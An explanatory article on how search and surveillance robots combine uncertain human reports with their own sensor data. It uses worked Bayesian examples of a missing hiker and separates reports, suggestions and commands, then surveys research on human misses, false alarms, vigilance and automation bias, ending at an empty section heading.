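# How robots weigh human advice that may be wrong

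## Using a person as a sensor

A robot that searches for a missing person, watches a building or explores unfamiliar ground can gather information with its own cameras, radar, microphones and map. It can also get information from people, who may have seen the missing person set off, may be watching a camera feed that the robot cannot reach, or may know the area. Robotics researchers call this use of people *collaborative sensing*, and they call the person a *human sensor*. They call the person's information "soft" data and the instruments' readings "hard" data.

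People have mostly steered robots, for example by using a joystick to decide where the machine goes. A person acting as a sensor instead reports what she sees and leaves the decision to the robot. If she mentions a red jacket by the stream, the robot updates its estimate of the situation and calculates whether the stream is now worth visiting. It would have to go there only if she had ordered it to.

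An engineer can measure an instrument's error rate on a bench, but people are harder to calibrate. They misperceive, misremember and guess, usually in good faith, and seldom say how sure they are. A robot therefore needs a way to determine how much to change its estimate based on what a person says.

### Three settings

In search and rescue, the person who calls for help may act as a sensor, supplying a few facts without directing the robots. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling*, simulate a wilderness search in which several drones look for several victims. Their example of a clue is a distress call: a father is with his seven-year-old child, and the two heard running water. A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) uses such clues to assign a priority to each cell of a map. From this call, it can infer that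 the pair probably headed for a stream and stayed near it, and that farther destinations are beyond the child's walking range. A separate optimiser then decides which drone flies to which cell, within battery limits. In simulation, the system consistently found everyone, which none of six baselines without a language model did. That comparison alone does not show how much the caller's information helped, because the model also used a terrain map and stored knowledge of how lost people behave.

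*Collaborative human-autonomy semantic sensing through structured POMDP planning* (Burks, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes an indoor surveillance game of cops and robbers. A robot cop chases a robber who moves at random from room to room, while a person elsewhere watches security cameras. The person can volunteer a statement, such as "The robber is not in the kitchen", or the robot can ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robber is in front of the chair. The person means well but can give false information by mistake, and never gives the robot orders. Because the cameras don't cover the whole building, the person can mostly report only where the robber isn't. The robot can also hunt without human input, which matters when the person is busy or absent.

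The planetary case comes from Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*. A scientist far away looks through a robot's camera and reports a good calcite specimen near the centre of a crater, and the robot uses the remark to narrow the area it will survey. Two things can go wrong even if the robot parses the sentence perfectly. The scientist may have mistaken a dull rock for an interesting one, or may have left unclear which of two wanted specimens, a round one or a large one, the remark concerns. (Not every scientist works with a robot on these terms. In the fieldwork of *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)* (2026), a legged robot proposes places to sample and the scientist approves or rejects them, so the scientist there also holds authority over the plan.)

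### What each side contributes

People extend the range of a robot's senses because they stand in other places and watch other cameras. They also recognise things the robot has no detector for. Burks and Ahmed's group give the examples of whether a room is occupied, what category an object belongs to and how it behaves. People also know the context, so someone who knows which rooms hold valuables can guess where a thief will go next. The robot can combine hundreds of weak and partly conflicting observations by one consistent rule, and can plan a route faster than a person.

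Machlev and Sarne (2020), in *Predicting Crowdworkers’ Performance as Human-Sensors for Robot Navigation*, tested this division of labour with a simulated robotic boat that scares pelicans off a fish pond. Workers hired online clicked on birds as they landed, and the boat planned its own route among the marks. Over a 15-minute session, 750 birds arrived. The boat deterred 465 on average across 74 different workers. It deterred 545 when a virtual reporter marked every bird, and the rest escaped because the boat was too slow or its route-planning imperfect. It deterred 286 when it had no reporter and circled the pond in rectangles.

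The average worker delivered roughly 70 per cent of the improvement that complete reporting would have brought, but the boat did better alone than with some of the workers. The results varied partly because some people, instead of acting only as sensors, marked just a few birds at a time to control the boat's route themselves.

Human input also improved results in other experiments. In *HARPS* (2021), Burks, Ray and colleagues had volunteers help a simulated uncrewed aircraft pursue a moving ground target, and the average capture rate was about double that of the aircraft alone. In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (2025), a search that fused human descriptions with robot measurements succeeded more often than a search using either source alone, whatever the limit on search steps. The robot's measurements reduced the uncertainty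 left by vague descriptions. In short missions, human descriptions alone did better than the robot's sensors alone.

### From operators to rescue robots

The idea grew out of remote driving. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) proposed in *Robot, asker of questions* that a robot should treat its operator as a resource it can query for information, like any other module of the system. Kaupp, Makarenko and colleagues (2005) described in *Adaptive human sensor model in sensor networks* a network of robots and human operators in which the operators submitted raw observations and the system converted them into probabilities.

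Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2009) described this role most clearly in *Using Humans as Sensors in Robotic Search*. They pointed out that operators of drones and ground robots were already working as "perceptual sensors" when they watched video to find targets, although designers usually think of the human as the consumer of the information a system gathers. Using people as sensors also suggested a way to run larger teams, because in an earlier experiment of theirs, adding robots put more strain on people who navigated than on people who only looked for targets.

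By 2021, the mathematics had advanced enough for a person using the HARPS system to sketch a pond on the robot's map, label it, and then refer to it in statements about the target. Language models later let robots accept ordinary sentences instead of phrases from a fixed menu. The drones in *BGC-Nav* (2026), for instance, start from a written description of the general area where people last saw the victims. A high-flying drone scores how well what it sees matches the description and builds a map of promising places, which then guides a second drone nearer the ground.

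These methods are not yet standard. *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that most existing rescue systems cannot use a responder's remark such as "victims may be near staircases". In *PA-SaR*, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) simulate teams of rescue robots. The robots learn about the scene from their own scans, and the people in the simulation are victims to find and lead to an exit.

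The University of Maryland's RoboScout system uses people as both sources and consumers of data. The team won the final of a three-year rescue competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in November 2026, as Herschbach (2026) reports in *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*. Its drones and robot dogs locate casualties, and an inference engine estimates each one's condition from their observations. Tucker (2026), who watched a rehearsal in a staged motorway pileup, describes dogs that detect screams with microphones and talk with victims. One asked a bloodied role player to move their arms. A medic reads the resulting map on a tablet, which is the consumer role that Lewis and colleagues started from.

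According to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, which relays an Ars Technica article, the team still drove its robots by hand for nearly 40 per cent of each run in the final.

### A hiker in one of four sectors

Suppose a hiker is missing in an area that the search team has divided into sectors A, B, C and D. Before any drone flies, the team estimates the probability that the hiker is in each sector as 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. These numbers are the drone's *belief*: a probability for every possibility it has not ruled out, adding up to 1. The belief before a new piece of evidence is the *prior*, and the belief after it is the *posterior*. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Gagnon and Beltrame, 2026) derives its prior from the terrain and updates it as the drones search.

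If the drone searches the sector where the hiker is, it detects him with probability 0.8. It never raises a false alarm, so a detection means he is in that sector. Suppose it searches A and finds nothing. Either he is elsewhere, or he is in A and the drone missed him. If he is in A, the probability of a miss is 0.2.

The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given possibility were true. Here the evidence is "found nothing in A", and its likelihood is 0.2 if the hiker is in A and 1 if he is in B, C or D. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior:

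P(sector | evidence) = P(evidence | sector) × P(sector) ÷ P(evidence)

The robot multiplies each sector's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results again add up to 1.

| Sector | Prior | Likelihood of finding nothing in A | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
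| D | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.68 | 1.00 |

A falls from first place to last but stays above zero. B, C and D all rise, although nobody has looked there. Their proportions to one another stay the same because the evidence did not distinguish between them. Zhang and Liu's group give their language model the same principle in words: a failed search lowers a cell's priority but does not prove the cell is empty. Human search commanders already reason in much the same way. The professionals interviewed for *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026) said they re-rank the places of interest and move their teams after each round of clues, sightings and negative results.

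The drone applies the same rule to a person's statement. It needs the probability that this person would say this if the hiker were in A, and the same for B, C and D. Getting these four numbers is the hard part, but once the drone has them, it can use the statement as it would a camera image.

### From belief to action

Where the drone should fly next depends on travel time and battery charge as well as its belief. After the failed search of A, sector B offers the best chance of success on the next flight, at 0.44 × 0.8, or about 0.35, compared with 0.24 for C. But if B were twenty minutes away and C only five, the drone might do better to search C first. A low battery could change the best choice again.

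The usual model for such choices is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the robot never sees the full situation, only evidence about it. "Markov" means that the next situation depends on the present one and on the robot's action, not on the longer history. The formal definition in HARPS has seven parts, which in the hiker's case would be:

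- the possible states, meaning every combination of the hiker's sector and the drone's position;
- the actions, such as flying to a sector and searching it;
- a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action (if the hiker stays put, only the drone's position changes);
- a reward, say a large gain for finding him and a small loss for every minute in the air;
- the possible observations, here "found" and "found nothing";
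- the likelihood of each observation in each state, the 0.8 and 0.2 from before;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A solution to a POMDP is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every belief the robot might hold. The best policy gives the largest expected total of discounted rewards. Computing it exactly is impractical for all but the simplest problems, so working systems approximate it.

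The model suits human sensors because it can treat questions as actions, just as it does flights. In HARPS, the planner can choose to move or to query the person, and it compares these options by the same standard. A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to lead to a better flight.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Now let a walker tell the search team that she saw the hiker in D, before the drone has flown anywhere.

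Suppose first that she is right and the drone ignores people. It flies each time to the sector with the highest probability in its own belief, so it searches A, B and C before reaching D on the fourth flight. She could have sent it to D at once. *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a household, where a robot whose owner has told it where the backpack is must still find it from scratch, because conventional mapping software relies only on onboard sensors.

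Suppose instead that she saw a different hiker, and that the drone treats everything people tell it as certain. It sets the probability of D to 1 and the rest to 0, then searches D and finds nothing. Bayes' rule multiplies D's 1 by 0.2 and the other sectors' zeros by 1. Dividing by the total, 0.2, brings D back to exactly 1. Zero times any likelihood is still zero, so the drone will keep searching D until its battery runs out, however many searches fail.

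Real systems rarely fail this starkly, but measurements show a weaker form of the error. Naveen and colleagues compared several ways of turning a sentence into a probability map and fused each map with a robot's camera data. Only one method, a model they had trained to give realistic margins of error, improved the final estimate. The others made it worse than if the robot had ignored the sentence, mainly because they were overconfident. Wakayama and Ahmed likewise warn that in the planetary survey, naively using a mistaken description can make the wanted rocks harder to find. Asking the scientist to double-check every remark would avoid some of these errors, but it would cause delays and add work for someone who may already have too much.

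After the walker's report, the drone's probability for D should usually be above 0.10 but below 1. The value depends on how often a walker like her would report D when the hiker was somewhere else.

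## Telling commands from reports and suggestions

The walker who saw someone in D was describing the world, so the drone only had to work out how far to believe her. Other people on a search say things like "check the ravine" or "stay out of B", and then the drone must also work out whether to obey. That depends on which of three kinds of input it has received:

- A *report* is a statement about how the world is, such as "he is north of the lake". The robot should believe it as far as it is credible.
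- A *suggestion* is an action that the speaker recommends and the robot may decline, such as "you could try the ravine". The robot should weigh it against its other options.
- A *command* is an instruction that binds the robot because of the speaker's authority. The robot should carry it out, whether or not the speaker is right about the facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) similarly distinguishes theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive is "content-independent", meaning the duty to follow it comes from who issued it. A 55 mph speed limit binds even a driver who is sure 60 would be safe.

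Some theorists add that, within a limited scope, a directive replaces competing reasons instead of outweighing them. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's order can override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but may not override the objection that the work is dangerous. Similarly, a search coordinator could have the authority to choose which sector a drone searches, but not to send it into the path of a rescue helicopter.

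### What remains if the speaker is wrong

Wording is a poor guide to whether a robot has received a command, a report or a suggestion. Thomas Hobbes pointed out in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who command and people who advise both say "do this", and that those in charge often phrase orders as advice, out of kindness or to encourage people. Statements can be just as ambiguous. In *Speech-Act Theory*, Harris and McKinney give the example "You can't park your car there", which could describe the local bylaws or be an order.

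A better test is to suppose that the speaker's factual belief is false, and see what force the input still has. If the walker saw a different hiker, her report gives the drone no reason to favour D. If a friend of the hiker recommends the ravine because "he always heads for water", and this hiker in fact avoids water, the recommendation loses its support. The drone might still search the ravine, but for its own reasons. If the coordinator orders a search of the ravine on the same mistaken belief, the order stands until she withdraws it. The drone should tell her anything it knows that she doesn't. (Whether it should ever refuse is a separate question.)

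The test works because a command and a report can fail in different ways. *Speech Act* explains this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical. If both lists had included butter but the trolley held margarine, the detective would have needed to correct his list, which is like a report. The husband would have needed to change what was in the trolley, because his wife's list is like a command.

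This test only identifies commands, since the robot has no reason to rely on either a report or a suggestion when the speaker is wrong. The robot can usually tell a report from a suggestion by its content, because a report describes a situation and a suggestion names an action.

The robot also needs to know who is speaking. "Check the ravine" is a suggestion if it comes from a passing walker and a command if it comes from the coordinator. Aviation uses fixed vocabulary to handle part of this problem. The glossary of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines air traffic control "instructions" as directives that require a pilot to act. The prefix "ATC advises" marks a relayed message as information only.

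### Some hard cases

Suppose the ravine is in sector C and the coordinator says "check the ravine". The drone should go, whatever the instruction reveals about her beliefs. It is less clear whether the drone should also raise its probability for C. She might have heard of a sighting there, or she might think the ravine is an unlikely place but want to rule it out because a fall there would be so dangerous. Working out how much an instruction reveals about the speaker's beliefs takes some mathematics.

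A priority area drawn on a map is more ambiguous. The coordinator could mean that the hiker is probably inside it, that the drone must search it first, or that she would like it to get more attention than the rest. If she would still want the area searched after learning that he was probably elsewhere, she has done more than report a belief. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by providing separate controls. In the rescue-drone interface of *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), the operator can change the probability of finding a target in a sub-area, and she uses different controls to assign the sub-area to a particular drone or to fly the drone by hand.

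A no-fly boundary is a command and usually gives no information about where the hiker is. If the coordinator drew it to keep drones away from a helicopter, it still applies after the helicopter has left, until she or someone else with authority lifts it. Setting the probability inside the boundary to zero would be a mistake, because the hiker could easily be there and the drone's estimate might lead the coordinator to send a ground team.

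"Stop" is the simplest command to classify, but a drone might mishear it. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that takes requests by voice, gesture or screen. It estimates how confident it is that it has understood each request, and does not move if that confidence is too low. The estimate covers what the operator asked for, not whether she is right. The rule makes sense for "go left", because staying put is usually safe. But a drone that thinks it may have heard "stop" should hover and check even if it is unsure, because an unnecessary pause delays it by only a few seconds.

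Nelson and colleagues' drone also checks each movement against the terrain, nearby drones and its own flight limits, and shortens or rejects any that would be unsafe. The operator's authority is limited, much like the manager's, but within those limits the drone follows her commands without checking whether she has a good reason for them.

### One remark, two records

Many inputs are both commands and evidence about the robot's surroundings. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a simulated rescue mission in which an operator driving a ground robot sees debris and pulls back on the joystick. The movement is a command to reverse, but it is also evidence that something ahead looked dangerous to her, which could be useful to a robot that had not detected the debris.

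A single message can contain both a report and a command. Suppose a ground team has walked through sector B, and the coordinator tells a search drone that has not yet flown, "He is not there, leave it." The first part is a report that could be wrong, because the team might have missed him, but the command to leave the sector applies even if they did. The drone should therefore store the probability that he is in each sector separately from the list of sectors it may enter.

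Suppose the report lowers the probability that the hiker is in sector B from 0.30 to 0.10, a figure chosen only for illustration. The probabilities of the other sectors rise in proportion. The drone then searches A, C and D once each and finds nothing. Each search again has a 0.2 chance of missing the hiker if he is in that sector.

| Sector | Prior | After the report | After searching A, C and D | May the drone enter? |
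|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.37 | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 | No |
| C | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.18 | Yes |
| D | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 | Yes |

B's probability has risen again and is now almost equal to A's. The drone still has to stay out of B, but it can report to the coordinator that the sector she closed now holds more than a third of the probability, and she can decide whether to reopen it. If the drone had recorded "leave it" as a probability of zero, B would have stayed at zero and the drone would have had no increase to report.

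It also helps to record why someone gave an order, if known. If the coordinator sends the drone to D only because the walker told her about D, her order contains no new evidence about the hiker. A drone that raised the probability of D once for the walker's report and again for the coordinator's order would count one sighting twice.

### Learning what the operator wants

An input can also be evidence about the operator's preferences. If she asks for more attention to trails near streams, the drone learns something about what she wants, even if it learns nothing certain about the hiker. In a POMDP, a report changes the robot's belief, a preference changes its reward, and a command restricts its available actions.

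Ray, Laouar and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search*, built a drone-search system around the operator's preferences. They explain that existing autonomous modes turn an operator's inputs into a fixed flight path, in which the drone visits a list of waypoints or sweeps back and forth over an area she has outlined. Their system instead treats the inputs as context for inferring what she cares about, then plans its own route.

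The operator can give three types of input. She can name priorities, such as "trails". She can sketch an area, label it and refer to it, as in "search north of the bridge". And she can mark individual points to visit or avoid. The system divides the map into cells and describes each by its features, such as how close it is to a trail, a stream or a building. With cells 100 metres wide, closeness is 1 on the trail itself, about 0.37 at 100 metres and 0.05 at 300 metres. The value of a cell to the operator is a weighted sum of these features:

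value of cell = (weight of trails × closeness to a trail) + (weight of streams × closeness to a stream) + …

The system infers the weights from the operator's stated priorities and the points she marks. When she names a priority, the system raises its starting estimate of that feature's weight. It assumes that if a cell's value is r, the probability that she marks it "visit" rather than "avoid" is e^r ÷ (1 + e^r). This probability is 0.5 for a value of 0, 0.88 for a value of 2 and 0.12 for a value of −2. The system then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from her marks to the weights that would best explain them. The drone used the same rule to update its belief about the hiker, but here the unknown is what the operator wants. From these weights, the system maps estimated values for the whole area, including places she never mentioned.

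The planner combines this map with a separate belief about where the missing person is. In the tests, it lost 1 point for each step, gained 1,000 for finding the person, and gained the value of each cell the first time the drone flew there. The reward for finding the person has to be larger than the value of any single cell, because otherwise the drone might fly to the places the operator favours and ignore its own evidence.

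Ray and colleagues considered using the preference map to estimate the missing man's location, but chose not to, so that the drone would stay properly uncertain about where he was. Keeping the two separate means that if a rescuer marks a stream because she believes the man is beside it, the system stores that factual belief as a preference. Searching half the stream and finding nothing then does not lower the value of the other half.

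To test the system, the researchers gave five members of the Boulder Emergency Squad, a volunteer rescue team in Colorado, a scenario in which a fly-fisherman had not come home. The rescuers marked up paper maps. The researchers entered these inputs into a simulation and ran 400 searches for each rescuer, from four starting points. The comparison system followed the rescuer's waypoints and sketched areas exactly as given, then swept the rest of the map.

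The new system found the man before the battery ran out in an average of 57.6 per cent of searches, against 39.1 per cent for the comparison. The paper reports this as "18% more", but the difference is 18.5 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly half. The gain varied widely between rescuers. The rate rose from 23.3 to 54.5 per cent with one person's inputs, but only from 45.8 to 51.0 per cent with another's.

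It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from understanding the rescuers, because the new system also had a better planner and the group did not report how that planner would have done without human input. The new system collected about 15 times as much reward per step, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because its planner was built to collect that reward and the comparison system was not. The experiment also did not test whether rescuers can sort their own inputs, because the researchers steered anyone who chose an unsuitable type to the right one.

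A successor called SAFARI has since flown on real drones. Aerospace America describes a trial in which 34 people each had 40 minutes to find six traffic cones, standing in for radioactive debris, on the University of Colorado's Boulder campus. They had to avoid simulated helicopter traffic, handle distractions and listen for clues on the radio. They could let the drone plan from a preference map, give it a few waypoints to connect, or steer it by joystick. According to Hunter Ray, who led the work, people who used the preference map found more cones, understood the situation better and thought the drone was less complex to operate. They also liked being able to switch between levels of control. Ray gave the magazine these results before publication, and he has founded a company to sell a product based on similar ideas, so the results need independent confirmation.

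SAFARI's operator needs the joystick for authority as well as convenience, because a preference only influences the drone's plan and can't override it. The simulated search aircraft in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) also takes both preferences and commands. A person can set its priorities, such as which quarter of the map to search, and let it choose the path, or can override it with an order to fly to a given point or hold its position.

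### Two sorting errors

A robot that treats a report as a command makes the speaker an oracle, someone whose word it never doubts. The drone did this when it set D to 1 on the walker's word and kept searching there. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whom McMyler discusses, argues that an authority can give people pre-emptive reasons, which replace their other reasons, for belief as well as for action. If the drone took the walker's report as such a reason, it would discard its prior and the evidence from every failed search. The search system in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025) instead lets each clue shift its probabilities according to the clue's strength and reliability.

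The design of a search order can also cause this error. In *UAVGENT* (2026), a language model directs a group of drones. When a user asks for a search, the system stores a region where it expects the target to be and gives the drones waypoints inside it. If they find nothing, it gives them new waypoints in the same region. If the user was only guessing where the target might be, the drones could keep searching the wrong place because the system treats the guess as a limit. Wakayama and Ahmed found that earlier methods for combining human observations with sensor data made a related assumption, that whatever the person mentioned really existed.

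The opposite error is to treat a command only as evidence, which takes away the operator's authority. Suppose the drone treats "leave it" as a hint that B is a poor place to look. Once B has climbed back to 0.36, a short flight there could look better than a long one to A, and the drone would go to B. If the coordinator repeated the command, the drone would count it only as another hint. If the drone also gave less weight to people who had been wrong before, each mistake she made would further weaken her control over it.

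A no-fly boundary would fail in the same way if a designer entered it as a set of "avoid" points in a system like Ray and colleagues'. Suppose each cell inside the boundary has a value of −5. A 1 per cent chance of a 1,000-point find is worth 10 points, so the drone would cross. Crossing is reasonable if the operator merely prefers that the drone avoid the area. But if she closed it because a helicopter is about to lift out an injured climber, the drone should stay away even if it is right about where the hiker is.

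## How people err when they report on a search

People who report on a search make several kinds of mistake. In the case of the walker and the hiker, they would be:

- *missed target*: he was in view and she walked past without noticing him;
- *false sighting*: she took a rock or a shadow for a person;
- *wrong identification*: she saw a real person, but it was someone else;
- *wrong location*: she saw him, but misjudged where he was;
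- *confused frame of reference*: she said "on the left" and meant her own left, but the drone took it to mean the left of the map;
- *stale information*: he was in D when she saw him and has since walked on;
- *deliberate falsehood*: she saw nobody and said that she had.

When a person misses a target, her silence misleads the drone, while the other mistakes mislead it through what she reports. The drone therefore needs at least two numbers for each person, which are how often she reports a target that is there and how often she reports one that isn't.

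### Misses and false sightings

Croatia's mountain rescuers search largely by checking photographs taken by drones. The drones take more than 2,000 pictures per day of searching, and a person needs 5 to 45 seconds to check each one, so one person would need 3 to 25 hours to check a day's pictures. For *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020) staged searches for people who pretended to be lost, in typical clothes and poses, and asked 48 participants to find them in the pictures. Each participant checked the pictures from two searches unaided and from two in which an algorithm had already marked possible people.

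Unaided, the participants found 66 per cent of the people on average, and only 53 per cent of the places they marked contained a person. Some found everyone quickly, while others took a long time and found fewer than one in five. Qualified experts did much better than the average member of the rescue service.

Miss rates also depend on what people are looking for and where. In *UAV‐assisted real‐time evidence detection in outdoor crime scene investigations* (2022), a team on foot searched small plots, the largest 30 by 85 metres, and found 70 of 80 objects. In *Bay watch* (2020), drone pilots spotted 12 per cent of 206 jellyfish while flying, and viewers of the recordings found 32 per cent. The viewers found an average of 76 per cent at one of the two sites, but hardly anyone found any at the other, either while flying or in the recordings.

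The 53 per cent figure implies that the *false-report rate*, the share of reports that don't describe the thing sought, is 47 per cent. A designer could easily misuse these figures, because they depend on how many pictures have a person in them. Suppose a viewer marks 66 per cent of the people she is shown and also marks something in 2 per cent of empty pictures (an invented figure). If 100 pictures in 1,000 contain a person, she makes 66 true reports and 18 false ones, so 21 per cent of her reports are false. If only one picture in 1,000 contains a person, about 97 per cent are false, although she is just as good at the task. A designer can more safely reuse the 2 per cent, which is her *false-alarm rate*, and calculate the false-report rate for each search.

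### Rare targets

Even her miss and false-alarm rates would probably change if people became that rare in the pictures. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues first showed it in an experiment where misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The effect probably occurs because people demand stronger evidence before they call something a target and give up sooner on scenes that seem empty, according to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026).

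*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that even trained searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, miss more targets when targets are rare, and that most attempts to reduce this effect have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) recounts that only one remedy helped people find more rare targets. It mixed in bursts of frequent targets and told people whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

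People's expectations can affect their reports, as can how common the target really is. If the coordinator tells a volunteer that the hiker is almost certainly in sector A, the volunteer will probably accept weaker evidence there. She would then be less likely to miss him in A, but more likely to mistake a rock for him.

### Keeping watch

People also detect less the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research, beginning with Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. Mackworth found that detection clearly declined after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. The decline can start sooner when people have something else to do. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*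 (2025) reports a decline within sessions of about 12 minutes, in which participants watched for signals while doing a driving task.

Researchers disagree about what declines. A tired observer may lose *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from everything else. Or she may keep her sensitivity but adopt a stricter *criterion*, reporting only what she is surer of. A 1977 review found that observers consistently became stricter, while losses of sensitivity were less common. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority. Klein and Feltmate point out that recent work has challenged that conclusion, partly because false alarms are so rare in many of these experiments, and partly because people may stop looking for a while. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes a similar argument, that much of the decline comes from motivation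 and effort.

The robot should treat these two kinds of decline differently. Suppose a volunteer watching video of sector B starts her shift with an 80 per cent chance of reporting the hiker if he is there and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if he isn't. By the end, she has become stricter and reports him only 60 per cent of the time when he is there. If her sensitivity hasn't changed, her false-alarm rate falls to about 1.3 per cent under the standard model of detection.

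| | Start of shift | End of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reports him if he is in B | 80% | 60% |
| Reports him if he is not in B | 5% | 1.3% |
| Probability of B after she reports him | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probability of B after she reports nothing | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Both posteriors start from B's prior of 0.30. Her sightings have become more trustworthy and her silence less so. A robot that discounted everything she said because she was tired would give her sightings too little weight. If she had lost sensitivity instead, it might be right to give less weight to both her sightings and her silence.

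### Too many robots

The experiment behind the human-sensor proposal by Lewis and colleagues shows how workload adds to these errors. Lewis and Sycara (2011) describe its design in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*. Forty-five paid participants worked with simulated robots in a maze-like building, first in teams of 4, then 8, then 12 robots. Fifteen participants did the whole job, choosing routes for the robots and looking for victims through their cameras. Another fifteen only explored, covering as much ground as they could. The last fifteen only searched for victims. Their robots followed a typical route recorded from the explorers, and they could turn the cameras or pause a robot but not steer it.

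Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) reported in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* that people who both explored and searched for victims performed better with eight robots than with four, but worse again with twelve. Their workload rose with each increase in team size. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) reported in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* that, with twelve robots, people doing both tasks found only half as many victims as people who only searched, yet explored roughly as much ground as people who only explored. Some victims had probably appeared on one robot's camera while the operator was busy with another robot, as Lewis and Sycara also suspect.

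Wang and colleagues concluded that designers should automate navigation and leave the searching to people. A robot that relies on an operator should also consider how many other robots she is handling. If she has twelve video feeds and says nothing about one of them, she may not have looked at it.

### The right person in the wrong place

In that experiment, to mark a victim they had spotted on the map, operators had to find the robot's position, work out which way it and its camera were facing, and match landmarks in the video to the map. Operators who only searched marked victims more accurately than those who did the whole job, but both groups became less accurate as the number of robots grew.

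A related experiment with four robots compared live video with stored panoramas. Across the two displays, participants marked an average of 4.5 victims within 2 metres of their true position, but only 2.7 within 75 centimetres. Live video gave better results, perhaps because its users could drive a robot closer to the victims before marking them.

These distances come from a simulated building, and the same misjudgement causes far larger errors over the longer distances outdoors. If an operator misreads a drone's heading by 10 degrees, she will misplace a person 100 metres away by about 17 metres, and a person 1 kilometre away by about 170 metres.

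A confused frame of reference causes a different pattern of error. If a witness says the hiker was on the left of the stream, which bank she means depends on whether she was facing upstream or downstream. Until the robot learns which way she was facing, it should divide the probability between the two banks, because a wider circle around the likelier bank would put much of the probability in the water.

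A report can also become false after someone makes it. In Machlev and Sarne's pond simulation, each bird that the boat hadn't yet scared away had a 4 per cent chance of leaving every second, so half of the birds would be gone within 17 seconds even if a worker had marked them perfectly. A hiker moves more predictably, but at 4 kilometres an hour he could be 2 kilometres from where the walker saw him half an hour ago. The drone should store the time of the sighting as well as the place, and spread the probability over a wider area as time passes.

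### When the robot points first

What the robot shows people can change what they report. In the Croatian study, the algorithm's marks helped participants find 72 per cent of the people instead of 66, and cut the average time per search from 1,495 to 1,110 seconds. But the share of their own marks that were correct fell from 53 to 46 per cent. (The paper's conclusion claims that it improved, which contradicts its results.)

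The marks did most harm where the algorithm had failed. Only 19 per cent of participants with marked pictures found the one person it had overlooked completely, compared with 44 per cent of those with unmarked pictures. Gotovac and colleagues think that participants concentrated on the marked places and neglected the rest of the picture. But participants must also have overlooked or rejected some of the algorithm's correct marks, because it found about 90 per cent of the people by itself.

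Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's output *automation bias*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people changed their identification to match incorrect AI advice. The rate was 9.0 per cent among the general public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct its errors if doing so took extra effort or if they held a favourable view of AI.

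A map of the robot's belief could have the same influence. Suppose the drone shows a volunteer that sector A has a probability of 0.40 and D only 0.10, so she studies the pictures of A and skims those of D. If she then reports finding nothing in D, the drone lowers D's probability further. It treats her report as independent evidence, although its own estimate partly caused it. Designers can reduce this risk by asking for her report before showing her the map, or at least recording what the drone had already shown her.

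The problem will matter more as drones do more of the searching and people check the results. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a simulated drone team that returned a median of 37 pictures per mission for an operator to check. In a typical wildfire mission, about four in ten pictures didn't show the fire. The study had no human participants, so nobody has yet tested how well people catch that system's errors.

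### Errors that extra witnesses cannot fix

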